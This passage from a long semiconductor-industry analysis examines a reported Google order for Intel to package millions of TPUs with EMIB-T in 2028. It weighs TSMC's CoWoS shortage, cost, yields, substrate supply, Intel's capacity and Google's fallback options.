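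A CoWoS die therefore can't go onto an EMIB substrate unchanged. Engineers would have to design a new bump layout, and the middle of the die would have far fewer points where power could enter. They would probably also have to change the die's top metal layers, because those distribute power from the bumps to the circuits. Links to dies that aren't neighbours would need new routes, or the dies would have to move. The engineers would then have to repeat the electrical, thermal and mechanical checks.

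Moving from EMIB to CoWoS would raise similar problems. An interposer could probably handle the coarse bumps more easily than a substrate could handle fine ones. But using bumps of two sizes requires careful control of height and solder, and TSMC's assembly process would have to allow for both sizes.

The same type of HBM stack can go into either company's package because an industry standard fixes its connections, although each combination still needs testing.

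Intel says that EMIB-T "enables design conversion from other packaging technologies". The vias do make conversion easier than with ordinary EMIB. A CoWoS die is designed to receive power for its memory interface from directly below, and EMIB-T can supply it there, so less of the power wiring has to change. Gardner suggests that customers can port designs without major modifications. That may be true before the die is made, but the bumps on a finished CoWoS die can't be moved.

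A company that wants to be able to use either Intel's or TSMC's packaging has to plan for both early. It could keep most of the compute die's circuits the same and prepare two versions of the top layers and the package, which would require additional masks, engineering and testing. The CoWoS backup that FUNDA reported at MediaTek would make sense as a second design of this kind, started well before it was needed.

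## Why would Google turn to Intel, and how much would it depend on it?

The most likely reason is that TSMC can't package enough AI chips. Intel's packaging may also be cheaper, and a second packager would give Google slightly more leverage over TSMC. Three million TPUs would be a fifth to a quarter of what one brokerage thinks Google wants in 2028. TSMC would probably package most of the rest, and it would still make the dies for the chips Intel packages.

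### TSMC's packaging shortage

C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, told shareholders in June that "it will be a long time before we can meet customer demand," according to Tom's Hardware. When an analyst asked him in July about competition from EMIB-T, Wei replied that TSMC's packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth", according to the transcript, *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). He welcomed the alternative because it would help TSMC sell more wafers, which are most of its business.

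Wei's admission that TSMC was holding its customers back is better evidence of a shortage than any analyst's estimate, because it was unflattering. He did have some reason to sound relaxed about a competitor.

TSMC has been adding capacity quickly. Capacity is usually measured in CoWoS wafers per month, where each "wafer" is a round sheet of interposers, not compute dies. Equipment suppliers put the figure at a little over 30,000 in 2024 and 70,000 in 2025, according to 东方财富网's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026). They expected more than 130,000 by the end of 2026, up from an original plan of 110,000.

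In *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, Monica Chen (2026) reported market talk of at least 200,000 wafers a month in 2027. Higher estimates differ mainly in timing. 东方财富网 mentions hopes of 240,000 to 260,000 by the end of 2027, while AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) gives 260,000 as the plan for 2028.

CoWoS capacity has roughly doubled each year, but customers still want more. Monica Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, reported in September that CoWoS and TSMC's two most advanced kinds of wafer were still in short supply.

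In October TSMC kept its 2026 capital budget at a record $60 billion to $64 billion. In July it had allotted 10% to 20% of that to packaging, testing, mask making and other items, so less than $13 billion is for packaging. TSMC has nearly 20 factories under construction, according to a Chinese transcript of the October call on the financial news site 华尔街见闻. It plans 13 factories for leading-edge chips and advanced packaging in Taiwan over the next few years, and five or six more abroad.

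Packaging lines are probably quicker to add than wafer factories. Packaging equipment takes seven to nine months to arrive, according to Chen, while a 3-nanometre factory that TSMC announced in October will not start volume production until the first half of 2028. The packaging shortage could therefore ease before the wafer shortage. But Google had to choose a packaging method for its 2028 chips well in advance, so it couldn't wait to see whether that would happen.

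#### Who gets the capacity

A few companies take most of TSMC's CoWoS output. In June, Tom's Hardware put Nvidia's share of 2026 demand at about 60% and the combined share of Broadcom and AMD at 26%, which leaves about 14% for all other companies.

Google's position is better than it looks from these figures, because Broadcom's share presumably includes the TPUs it supplies to Google. But MediaTek's TPUs have to come out of the remaining 14%, where MediaTek competes with every other designer of custom chips.

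In August, Morgan Stanley expected AMD's share of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity to rise in 2027 and Nvidia's to fall, according to *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026). Nvidia could still get more chips from a smaller share if total capacity grows, since half of 200,000 wafers is more than 60% of 130,000. In September, Chen's supply-chain sources still described Nvidia and Apple as dominating TSMC's advanced wafers and packaging, although Amazon's chip unit had gained some 3-nanometre capacity.

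There are other alternatives besides Intel. Wang (2026) reported in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* that the assembly-and-test companies working with TSMC were expanding too. Nvidia and the big cloud companies are also looking to one of these partners, Amkor, and to the Taiwanese foundry UMC, according to AsiaAI.FYI. But Tom's Hardware considers Intel's EMIB the only alternative that AI chip designers can realistically qualify in volume before 2030. That claim may be too strong for AI chips in general, but it is more convincing for a package as large as Humufish's.

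### How many TPUs does Google want?

The highest forecast comes from Fubon, the brokerage that expects Google to want 12 to 15 million TPUs in 2028. Tom's Hardware's *Google could build more AI accelerators than Nvidia sells in 2028* quotes Fubon's reasoning. The ninth-generation chips will have four compute dies each, so Fubon expects Google's use of manufacturing capacity to more than double from 2027 to 2028. It doubts that TSMC could meet that demand alone and concludes that "Intel's supply is a must by 2028".

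Fubon estimates Nvidia's data-centre GPU volume at 8.2 million units in 2026 and 12.4 million in 2028, so Google could match or overtake Nvidia in units. Matching Nvidia in units would not mean matching it in computing power, because the number of dies per unit and their speed can differ. Nvidia's GPUs are sold out, so its volume is also limited by how many it can get made.

Fubon's forecast is roughly in line with others for the whole TPU family. In June, Mujtaba put the 2027 total at 10 to 11 million TPUs, and Fubon's range would be a rise of 9% to 50% from that.

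Google would use many of these chips itself, for Gemini and its other services, and rent out or supply the rest. Anthropic is the largest outside user with a firm figure. It is due to receive about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU-based computing through Broadcom from 2027. If each chip needed a round 1,500 watts, including its share of cooling and networking, that would be about 2.3 million TPUs. Oracle's cloud and the companies that now install TPUs in their own data centres add to the demand.

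On the same assumption, 12 to 15 million TPUs would need 18 to 22.5 gigawatts, or five to six times Anthropic's amount. Google would have to find buildings and electricity for them at about the same time, though some would replace older chips. This is a reason to be wary of the top of Fubon's range.

Wei gave another reason in July. He said he believed each customer's forecast, but that "all the truth together is not a truth", because chief executives are paid to be aggressive. TSMC therefore checks how far its customers' data centres have progressed before it builds capacity. Fubon's figure is for what Google "plans to have", the kind of number Wei discounts.

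Three million chips are 25% of 12 million and 20% of 15 million. If Google gets only 10 million TPUs in 2028 and Intel still packages all three million, Intel's share would be 30%.

### How much CoWoS capacity would the order save?

Mujtaba relayed a report that TSMC would raise its CoWoS allocation for the TPU v8x, apparently Zebrafish, from 70,000 wafers to 160,000, enough for 3.2 million chips, or 20 per wafer.

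At the same rate, three million packages would take 150,000 wafers, slightly more than TSMC's monthly output at the end of 2026. But Humufish is reportedly much larger than Zebrafish, at 9.5 reticles by FUNDA's estimate, so fewer would fit on a wafer. In a regular grid, a wafer holds 20 interposers of about three reticles each, about ten of 5.5 reticles, or six of eight reticles.

The table compares these cases with a year of CoWoS output at 260,000 wafers a month, the figure reported for 2028. It does not account for faulty packages.

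| Packages per wafer | Wafers for 3 million TPUs | Share of a year's CoWoS output | Wafers for 12–15 million TPUs | Share of a year's CoWoS output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (about 3 reticles) | 150,000 | 5% | 600,000–750,000 | 19–24% |
| 10 (about 5.5 reticles) | 300,000 | 10% | 1.2–1.5 million | 38–48% |
| 6 (about 8 reticles) | 500,000 | 16% | 2–2.5 million | 64–80% |

The bottom row is the most realistic for a chip of Humufish's reported size. The order would then spare TSMC at least 500,000 wafers, more than three times the simple calculation's result.

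The last column shows why Fubon thinks Google needs Intel. If all of Google's TPUs were as large as Humufish, they would take at least 64% of TSMC's CoWoS output, more than Nvidia's share in 2026. That is an extreme case, because Google will probably still be buying smaller chips in 2028. But even at ten TPUs per wafer, Google would need 38% to 48% of the output, and Nvidia, AMD and Amazon also want more of it.

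Moving three million packages to Intel would only partly solve the problem. At ten TPUs per wafer, the remaining 9 to 12 million would still take 29% to 38% of TSMC's output. TSMC could also give the freed capacity to Nvidia or AMD rather than Google.

### Is Intel cheaper?

Bernstein estimates that CoWoS costs $900 to $1,000 for a processor like Nvidia's Rubin, compared with a few hundred dollars for EMIB, according to Tom's Hardware. If "a few hundred" means $300 to $500, the difference is $400 to $700 per package, or $1.2 billion to $2.1 billion for three million packages. EMIB is cheaper partly because it needs no interposer.

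The gap may widen if TSMC raises its CoWoS prices. In October, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* relayed supply-chain reports that they might rise by as much as 20%. TSMC has not confirmed the reports. A 20% increase would add $180 to $200 to Bernstein's figure for CoWoS and $540 million to $600 million to the saving.

These figures are uncertain because EMIB-T has almost no production record at Humufish's size. The package may cost more than Bernstein's estimate for EMIB, but a CoWoS interposer for Humufish would probably also cost more than one for Rubin, so the saving could be larger or smaller. MediaTek might also keep part of the saving, since it manages production.

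Yield could matter more than the price of packaging. If a failed package ruins $5,000 of dies and memory (an illustrative figure), each additional percentage point of failures costs about $50 per chip. An Intel yield 8 to 14 percentage points below TSMC's would then erase the saving of $400 to $700.

The saving is also only 4% to 7% of the chip's price, based on FUNDA's estimate of $10,000 for a Humufish. Google would probably pay Intel as much as TSMC charges if it couldn't get the chips otherwise. Cost is therefore a good secondary reason for using Intel, but it probably wouldn't have been enough to make Google redesign its package around a new supplier's method.

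Other observers give cost more weight. TechNews' *Google TPU 傳放棄台積電 CoWoS 轉向英特爾 EMIB-T，以分散風險與降低成本* (2026) gives lower cost and spreading risk as Google's motives. It also notes that Google has used CoWoS since its third-generation TPU, so the change is large. SemiAnalysis, quoted by 龙, also emphasises cost and the benefit of a second supplier. Neither account is based on a statement from Google.

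### Would Intel give Google more bargaining power?

TSMC is in a strong position to set prices, with a gross margin of 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Monica Chen, 2026) reported that supply-chain sources heard TSMC asserting its bargaining power more openly on its October earnings call.

Intel would give Google a working alternative to TSMC for packaging, and a customer with an alternative can usually negotiate a better price. Google could ask TSMC for more CoWoS capacity or a smaller price increase, and have Intel package more of its chips if TSMC refused.

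But the threat is weak while CoWoS is sold out, because TSMC could give any capacity Google gave up to another customer the same day. Wei said in July that he was glad for others to take some of the load. Google also can't threaten to move its wafers, which matter much more to TSMC than packaging does.

Google's leverage would grow if packaging became plentiful, because TSMC would have to compete for work it can now turn away. Wei already sounded more competitive in October than in July. "We have no intention of leaving business opportunities to others," he said (translated from the transcript on 华尔街见闻), though he was talking mainly about wafer capacity.

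Competition from Intel could therefore lower Google's packaging costs after 2028, even if Google never orders from Intel again.

### Production in the United States

Intel could also package TPUs in the United States. Intel's *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (2026) say that the "vast majority" of the company's 2027 capital spending will go to its American sites. TSMC is building there too. In July it raised its planned investment in Arizona, which includes packaging plants, by $100 billion to $265 billion. By October it was also studying sites in Texas. According to AsiaAI.FYI, some wafers TSMC makes in Arizona may still have to go to Taiwan for packaging.

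Packaging the chips in America would protect Google against some disruptions, such as an earthquake at a packaging plant in Taiwan, and might please the US government, but it would not give Google an American supply chain. JPMorgan expects TSMC to make Humufish's compute die on its 2-nanometre process, and TSMC is increasing 2-nanometre production in the Taiwanese cities of Hsinchu and Kaohsiung. TSMC's second Arizona factory, due to begin production in the third quarter of 2027, will make 3-nanometre wafers. Humufish's I/O die could in principle come from there, but its compute die would almost certainly have to be shipped from Taiwan.

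If a war or blockade cut off Taiwan, Intel would soon have no compute dies to package. American production looks like the weakest of the four motives, and neither TechNews nor SemiAnalysis lists it among Google's reasons.

### Google would still depend on TSMC

The order would ease one of the limits on Google's supply. TSMC would still have to make all the compute dies, and three million Humufish, with four each, need 12 million working ones. They also need 12 million I/O dies, reportedly from TSMC's 3-nanometre lines.

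Nobody has published the size of Humufish's compute die. As an illustration, if each die were 400 square millimetres and a wafer yielded 96 good ones, twelve million dies would take 125,000 wafers. At 800 square millimetres and 29 good dies per wafer, they would take about 410,000. Logic repair, as in Ironwood, could reduce the number of wafers needed.

TSMC expects its yearly 2-nanometre capacity to more than double in 2027, which should help. But phone makers and other AI chip designers want that capacity too. Intel expects shortages of advanced wafers, memory and substrates to last for the foreseeable future.

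Epoch AI's estimates suggest that packaging was much scarcer than leading-edge wafers around the end of 2024. At that time, more packaging would have led fairly directly to more chips. Now the customer must also be able to get more wafers. If TSMC supplied dies for two million Humufish in 2028, Intel could package at most two million, however much capacity it had reserved for Google.

TSMC has a reason to supply the dies because it earns money on every wafer, whoever packages the chips. Wei welcomed EMIB-T for that reason. Google faces a greater risk from a shortage of TSMC wafers than from TSMC punishing it for using Intel.

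Google's dependence on Intel would be mostly limited to Humufish, but for that chip it would be nearly complete. Using two packagers spreads the risk across Google's TPUs as a whole, but it does much less to protect a chip that only one of them is prepared to package. If Intel were six months late, Google could lose half of a year's Humufish supply, or 10% to 13% of the TPUs in Fubon's forecast.

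According to 龙, SemiAnalysis considers CoWoS the fallback if Intel falls behind schedule, but also notes that CoWoS is in short supply. In October an analyst asked Wei whether TSMC would step in if a competitor failed to deliver. He didn't answer directly, saying only that getting customers' products to market was TSMC's first priority. Even if TSMC were willing, packaging three million chips of this size would use about two months of its entire CoWoS output in 2028, and Google would need a CoWoS version of the chip ready.

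### What the order would be worth to Intel

At $300 to $500 per package, three million packages would bring Intel $0.9 billion to $1.5 billion. That is $225 million to $375 million a quarter if spread evenly over 2028.

Intel's foundry division earned $293 million from outside customers in the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter, its total revenue was $6.7 billion, including sales to Intel's other divisions (Xinhua, *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct*, 2026). Intel subtracted $6.3 billion of sales between its own divisions when calculating company revenue for that quarter (Blackwood, *Intel’s Q3’26 financial results*, 2026). If nearly all of those sales came from the foundry, it earned roughly $400 million from outside customers. The $6.7 billion and $6.3 billion figures are rounded, so the true amount could easily be $50 million or $100 million higher or lower.

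The TPU order could therefore nearly double Intel's outside foundry business from its level in late 2026, but it would do little for the division's overall finances. The foundry lost $1.9 billion in the third quarter, according to *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss* (Hsiao, 2026). A full year of revenue from the order would not cover that loss, even if Intel had no packaging costs.

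Bernstein's estimate also looks low compared with what Intel expects. Zinsner, Intel's finance chief, has spoken of packaging deals worth billions of dollars a year. To reach $2 billion a year at $300 to $500 per chip, Intel would have to package four to nearly seven million chips. Either it expects large orders from other customers, such as Microsoft and perhaps Amazon, or it charges more than Bernstein's estimate. A higher price is quite possible for a package as large as Humufish's, and it would reduce Google's saving by the same amount.

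## Can Intel package millions of TPUs by 2028?

Intel can probably package millions of TPUs, but producing three million working ones in 2028 would leave little room for delay. It has started producing packages of about the right size and has shipped simpler packages in far larger numbers. It has not published yield or monthly output for the large packages.

Intel gave its fullest account so far at the press briefing on 4 December. The main speaker was Seok-Hee Lee, a former chief executive of SK hynix who joined Intel in June and runs its packaging manufacturing. 권 reported that Lee saw no reliability obstacle for the first EMIB-T batches, which Intel is making for an unnamed customer.

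Those batches are progress since the spring. In April, Counterpoint was still describing EMIB-T as going through qualification, and Bernstein later cautioned that no outside customer had used EMIB in production. Intel says EMIB has been in mass production since 2017 "with Intel and external silicon". Both statements can be true, because "external silicon" could mean another company's memory or die inside an Intel product.

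### Half a million solder joints

Once the bridges are in the substrate, a machine places the dies on top, and heat melts their solder bumps, which bond to the pads below. These are ordinary assembly steps, but they can go wrong. A bump that doesn't reach its pad leaves a gap in the circuit, and one that spreads too far touches its neighbour and causes a short. A tilted bridge, a speck of dirt or a die placed a few micrometres out of position can cause either fault. EMIB also uses both fine and coarse bumps, which must all meet their pads when the die comes down.

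The number of bumps makes this hard. A 3 by 18 millimetre bridge completely covered with bumps 45 micrometres apart would have about 27,000 of them, and 20 such bridges would have more than half a million. For 99.5% of the bridges to work, no more than about one bump in five million could fail.

The real requirement is a little looser, because the gap between dies has no bumps and designers can include spare connections that let a chip route signals around a bad joint. *HBM 3사 검증 마친 인텔…AI 대응 첨단 패키징 강화* (권, 2026) reports that Intel develops repair algorithms with its customers. These algorithms probably handle this kind of rerouting.

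A small failure rate at each bridge adds up across a package. If each of 20 bridges has a 99.9% chance of working, and failures are independent, all 20 will work in about 98% of packages (0.999^20). The table shows what that would mean for an order of three million. The success rates and the $5,000 of dies and memory in each package are illustrative. The part counts, four compute dies and twelve HBM stacks, come from FUNDA's description of Humufish.

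| Success at each bridge | Good packages | Attempts for 3 million good ones | Failed packages | Parts in the failed packages | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 98% | 3.06 million | 61,000 | 0.24 million compute dies, 0.73 million HBM stacks | $0.3 billion |
| 99.5% | 90% | 3.33 million | 333,000 | 1.3 million compute dies, 4 million HBM stacks | $1.7 billion |
| 99% | 82% | 3.66 million | 659,000 | 2.6 million compute dies, 7.9 million HBM stacks | $3.3 billion |

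A packaging yield of 90% instead of 98% would cost about $1.4 billion more, which is similar to what Google might save by using Intel. The loss would be smaller if Intel could repair some failed packages or Google could use them with some parts switched off.

Bridge failures are unlikely to be fully independent. A badly bent substrate can spoil ten bridges at once, and ten failures in one package do less harm than one failure in each of ten packages. The same average failure rate per bridge could therefore give a better package yield than the table shows. The table also excludes all faults unrelated to the bridges.

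### What the published yields measure

In May, TrendForce's *Intel’s EMIB Reportedly Gains Traction at Google, Meta* (2026) relayed a report that EMIB yields had reached about 90%. Kuo considered the figure very positive but warned against reading too much into it. He described it as a technology validation yield, from a method Intel was still developing.

Kuo wrote that Intel's benchmark is the ordinary package in which dies sit directly on a substrate. The industry generally makes those with yields above 98%. He expected raising yields from 90% to 98% to be harder than reaching 90%. One reason may be that Intel would have to cut the failure rate at each bridge from five in a thousand to one in a thousand, as the table shows.

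| Date in 2026 | Statement | What it seems to measure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | About 90% | Test packages during development | Kuo |
| End of July | "Very good" | Intel's EMIB process for MediaTek's second AI chip | MediaTek |
| August | Close to 90% | Package assembly | TechNews; TrendForce |
| August | About 50% | Substrates | TechNews |
| December | Above the year-end target | Substrates, or the whole product (accounts differ) | Intel |

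*Intel EMIB yields hit target, MediaTek eyes 2028 ASIC ramp* (Liu, 2026) reports MediaTek's remark. The remark is encouraging because bad yields would hurt MediaTek, but the company also had investors to reassure. By October, its executives were answering rumours that Intel's yields were poor.

The assembly yield reported in August is about the same as the one reported in May. TrendForce wrote in August that EMIB-T's yield had improved significantly, so either the improvement came before May or outlets were repeating an old figure.

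Accounts of the December briefing differ on which yield Lee said was ahead of its year-end target. 장 (2026), in *인텔, 'EMIB-T' 내년 양산 본격화...메모리 빅3와 검증 완료*, and 권 report that Lee meant the substrate yield, while 李 applies the remark to the product as a whole. Two of the three accounts favour substrates, and if they are right, Lee gave no new information about how often assembly succeeds. 李 also notes that Intel gave no yield figure for the nine-reticle package.

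The 70% yield in *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer* (Shilov, 2026) is for wafers made with Intel's 18A process, not for packaging. Humufish reportedly doesn't use 18A.

### Why large packages bend

Silicon typically expands by about 3 parts per million for each degree it warms, and an organic substrate by about 15. Solder sets at roughly 220°C, and the package then cools by about 200 degrees. Over the 60 millimetres from the centre of a 120-millimetre package to its edge, an unattached substrate would shrink about 0.14 millimetres more than silicon would, which is three times the distance between neighbouring fine bumps.

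The solder holds the parts together, so they can't shrink freely. Instead, the package bends, as a strip of two bonded metals does when its temperature changes, and some of the strain stays in the joints. While the solder is still liquid, bending can lift the bumps in one area off their pads and squash those in another. Joints that form properly may still crack later as the chip heats and cools in use. A bent package is also harder to solder to a circuit board and to press against a cooling plate.

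At the same curvature, the height of the bend grows with the square of the package's width, so a 120-millimetre package would bend 2.25 times as far out of flat as an 80-millimetre one. To reduce bending, manufacturers can add stiffer materials or a metal frame and balance the layers above and below the substrate's core.

TrendForce considers EMIB less likely to warp than CoWoS because it has no large interposer. That is reasonable, but Humufish could still warp because it would have several thousand square millimetres of silicon on an organic board. Intel's 240-millimetre sample warped badly, which suggests that Intel hasn't solved the problem for every size. But the sample has four times the area of the package now in production, so it is weak evidence of whether Humufish will be flat enough.

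李 reported that Lee named warping as one of the main challenges, along with the reliability of the microbumps and the shrinkage of the insulating layers as manufacturers build them up. According to 장, Intel has developed a way to control warping at 14 reticles. If the method works in production, it should easily control warping at nine.

SemiAnalysis expects that as packages grow, fitting enough wires into the bridges will become less of a constraint, while forming the bumps, placing the dies accurately and assembling everything without faults will become more of one. This agrees well with Lee's list.

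### Memory that works on EMIB-T

HBM is hard to package. The packager can't open a finished stack to fix a fault, and has to bond it without overheating it or cracking its very thin dies. After bonding, thousands of connections have to carry signals cleanly while the compute die next to the stack gives off a lot of heat. A joint can pass a test at room temperature but fail when hot, or after several hundred cycles of heating and cooling.

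The Next Web reported in June that SK hynix was testing its memory with Intel's packaging. A few days earlier, *LG Innotek targets Intel EMIB substrate chain with SK Hynix samples* (Wang, 2026) reported that the Korean component maker LG Innotek was sending SK hynix early samples of substrates for EMIB. A memory maker has little use for such substrates except to build and test packages, so the two reports support each other.

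By December, according to Lee, Intel had validated HBM from three memory makers for the nine-reticle package. 장 names them as Samsung, SK hynix and Micron. 권 and 李 infer the same names and consider the inference safe because those three dominate the market. Lee led the development of two generations of HBM at SK hynix, so he knows what such tests should cover.

This removes one of the larger doubts from the summer. It could also let Google, which buys the memory for its MediaTek chips itself, choose among three sellers. But GeekRadar points out that the validation is for a class of package, so any particular chip would still need its own electrical and thermal tests with each company's stacks. The accounts also don't specify the generation of HBM, and Humufish reportedly needs HBM4 or HBM4E.

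### The supply of large substrates

The weakest published number is for substrates. TechNews lists Ibiden of Japan as the main maker of the organic panels that hold the bridges, alongside Shinko, also of Japan, Unimicron of Taiwan and AT&S of Austria.

The insulating film above the bridges shrinks as it hardens, which can move the pads on the surface out of line with the dies. If the film shrinks by one part in ten thousand, a pad that sits 60 millimetres from the centre moves by 6 micrometres. If it shrinks by one part in a thousand, the pad moves by 60 micrometres, more than the distance to the next bump. A manufacturer can correct for this by printing the pattern slightly larger, but only if it knows in advance how much each panel will shrink. That is presumably why Lee spoke of predicting the shrinkage.

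A panel also yields fewer good substrates when they are larger. SemiAnalysis describes Intel's 240-millimetre package as a quarter of a panel, so a panel should hold 16 substrates of 120 millimetres or 36 of 80 millimetres. If half of the 120-millimetre substrates are good and defects land at random, as in the earlier example with dies, about 73% of the 80-millimetre ones would be good. A panel would then yield 8 good substrates at the larger size or 26 at the smaller.

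At eight usable substrates per panel, 3.33 million assembly attempts would need about 417,000 panels. Raising the substrate yield to 75% would cut that to 278,000.

A bad substrate costs much less than a bad package if the maker finds the fault before anyone attaches dies. The loss is then a board and some small bridges, but no HBM or compute dies. A 50% yield matters mainly because it halves the number of usable substrates the same factories can produce. Substrates are already in short supply, and CoWoS packages need large ones too.

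The 50% figure is doubtful. TechNews gives it as the yield that suppliers had reached by August, but TrendForce describes about 50% as an initial target that Unimicron was still working towards. One could easily be a garbled version of the other. This affects how to read Lee's statement in December, because Intel hasn't published the year-end target. If the target was 50%, many substrates could still be defective even with yields ahead of it, but if it was 80%, the supply problem is largely over.

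Supply should grow in any case. TrendForce reported that Unimicron had commitments from customers and was working with two Japanese suppliers towards mass production in 2027. LG Innotek would be another source if it qualifies, though a newcomer is unlikely to add much supply by early 2028.

### Enough lines in New Mexico and Malaysia

Intel has been expanding its packaging plants since at least the summer. Chen's *Intel reassigns global fabs, eyes early 14A and EMIB-T AI wins* (2026) cites supply-chain sources as saying that Intel had restarted manufacturing sites around the world after investments from the US government, SoftBank and Nvidia. Edaily's *인텔, '피자처럼 굽는' 차세대 반도체 포장 기술로 AI 시장 공략* (2026) describes Rio Rancho, New Mexico, as Intel's base for advanced packaging.

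The clearest expansion is in Penang, Malaysia. 권 reported in December that construction of the advanced packaging plant there was 99% complete. A new assembly building, PG18, began initial operations in 2026 and will officially open in January 2027. Intel plans to spend about $2.7 billion on equipment and automation at the site over 2027 and 2028. According to 李, the lines will produce both EMIB and Foveros Direct packages, so not all of the money is for packages like Humufish's.

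Intel may already have some relevant experience in Penang. In August, TrendForce relayed analysts' speculation that Intel's Malaysian plants were doing advanced packaging work. The analysts reasoned that nobody else in the country could add HBM to chips at scale.

The assembly-and-test company Amkor gives Intel another site. Amkor's EMIB work in South Korea is on schedule, according to ETNews's account of the briefing.

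These sources don't give any plant's monthly capacity for EMIB-T packages. To fill the order at a 90% yield, Intel would have to start about 9,100 packages a day throughout 2028. If each package has twenty dies, counting the HBM stacks, Intel's machines would have to place about 127 dies a minute around the clock.

Intel has averaged more than 16 million EMIB and Foveros units a year since 2017, so millions of TPUs wouldn't be an extraordinary number for it. But most of those units were simpler than the TPU packages, so the average doesn't show how fast Intel can make them.

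Spending planned for 2028 will also come too late for much of the 2028 order. Delivery takes seven to nine months, so a machine ordered in spring 2028 would reach the plant around the end of the year. Intel needs to order most of the equipment for three million TPUs by the middle of 2027.

### From first batches to millions

Even if Intel has validated EMIB-T, it may not be able to make it in volume. Validation shows that a design can work and survive its stress tests, but engineers make only a limited number of packages for it and can give each one close attention. Intel supplied more than 20 test chips to foundry customers in 2026, according to 권. Volume production has to give the same result every day, on several lines, with materials from several suppliers.

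Small batches give only a rough estimate of the yield. If Intel makes 100 packages and two fail, the measured yield is 98%, but the long-run yield could plausibly be anywhere from about 93% to nearly 100%. At 93%, more than 200,000 of three million packages would fail.

Lee may well be right that only Intel has started producing nine-reticle packages, but he was describing first batches. Mark Gardner, who runs Intel's packaging business, said that preparations for a larger ramp in 2027 were going smoothly, 장 reported. Intel also named Amazon Web Services, Cisco and Microsoft as adopters of its advanced packaging. Google was not on the list in 권's ETNews account, but that is weak evidence against a TPU order, given Intel's policy on naming customers.

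For Google, the start date matters more than the yield. Suppose production rises evenly to its full rate over six months. If production starts in January 2028, Intel gets the equivalent of nine months at the full rate that year, and that rate must be about 370,000 attempts a month. With an April start, Intel gets the equivalent of six months and needs about 556,000 attempts a month.

If Intel can package 370,000 TPUs a month at a 90% yield, an April start would produce two million good TPUs in 2028, a million fewer than planned. With a January start, raising the yield from 90% to 98% would add only about 270,000. A poor yield would be expensive, but Google could still get most of its chips.

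MediaTek currently schedules production of its second AI chip for the first quarter of 2028, which fits the January case only if there are no further delays. Three million TPUs within the year therefore looks optimistic. Two million seems more plausible, and the rest could follow in early 2029. This estimate depends heavily on how quickly Intel can increase production, which nobody outside the companies knows.

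### What Google could do if Intel is late

Google's simplest response to a short delay would be to wait. TSMC could go on making the compute dies, and Google could store them with the HBM until Intel caught up. Parts for a million packages would tie up $5 billion at the illustrative $5,000 each. Google would also have unused data-centre space and electricity, though it could fill some of the space with older TPUs or Nvidia GPUs if it could get them.

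Amkor might help if Intel had too few packaging lines. The design would stay the same, although Google and MediaTek would have to qualify the second site. Amkor couldn't do much about a substrate shortage or a fault in EMIB-T, because it would need the same substrates and would presumably follow the same process.

Going back to CoWoS would be much slower, because engineers would have to redesign part of the compute die and test the package again. The Commercial Times' schedule for Humufish allows about a year from first tape-out to shipment. If Google discovered a serious problem in mid-2027 and a CoWoS version took as long, the new chips would arrive around mid-2028. Reusing the lower layers of the compute die might save a few months. The backup FUNDA reported at MediaTek could save more, if it is far enough along.

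TSMC would also need a CoWoS package large enough for the chip. Its 14-reticle version is due only in 2028, when Google would already need the package in volume. Google could ask for a half-size Humufish with two compute dies and six stacks of memory, which might fit today's CoWoS. But none of the reports mentions such a plan, and Google's software and networks would have to handle twice as many chips.

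Even with a finished design, Google would need about half a million scarce CoWoS wafers for three million full-size packages. CoWoS also has production risks. Design & Reuse's *TSMC's HBM-Packaging Yield Issues Help Intel, Analysts Say* reports that TSMC has yield problems with HBM.

Google could instead order more of the TPUs that already use CoWoS, including Broadcom's. This would avoid the redesign, but Google would still have to wait for CoWoS capacity, so it would have to decide many months before it needed the chips. The most realistic use of TSMC seems to be a partial switch, with extra Broadcom chips replacing some of the missing Humufish.

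TrendForce reported in August that TSMC was developing its own "EMIB-like" packaging method. If it used bump layouts similar to Intel's, Google might eventually be able to return to TSMC with fewer changes to a chip designed for Intel. There is no sign that the method will be ready for the 2028 order.
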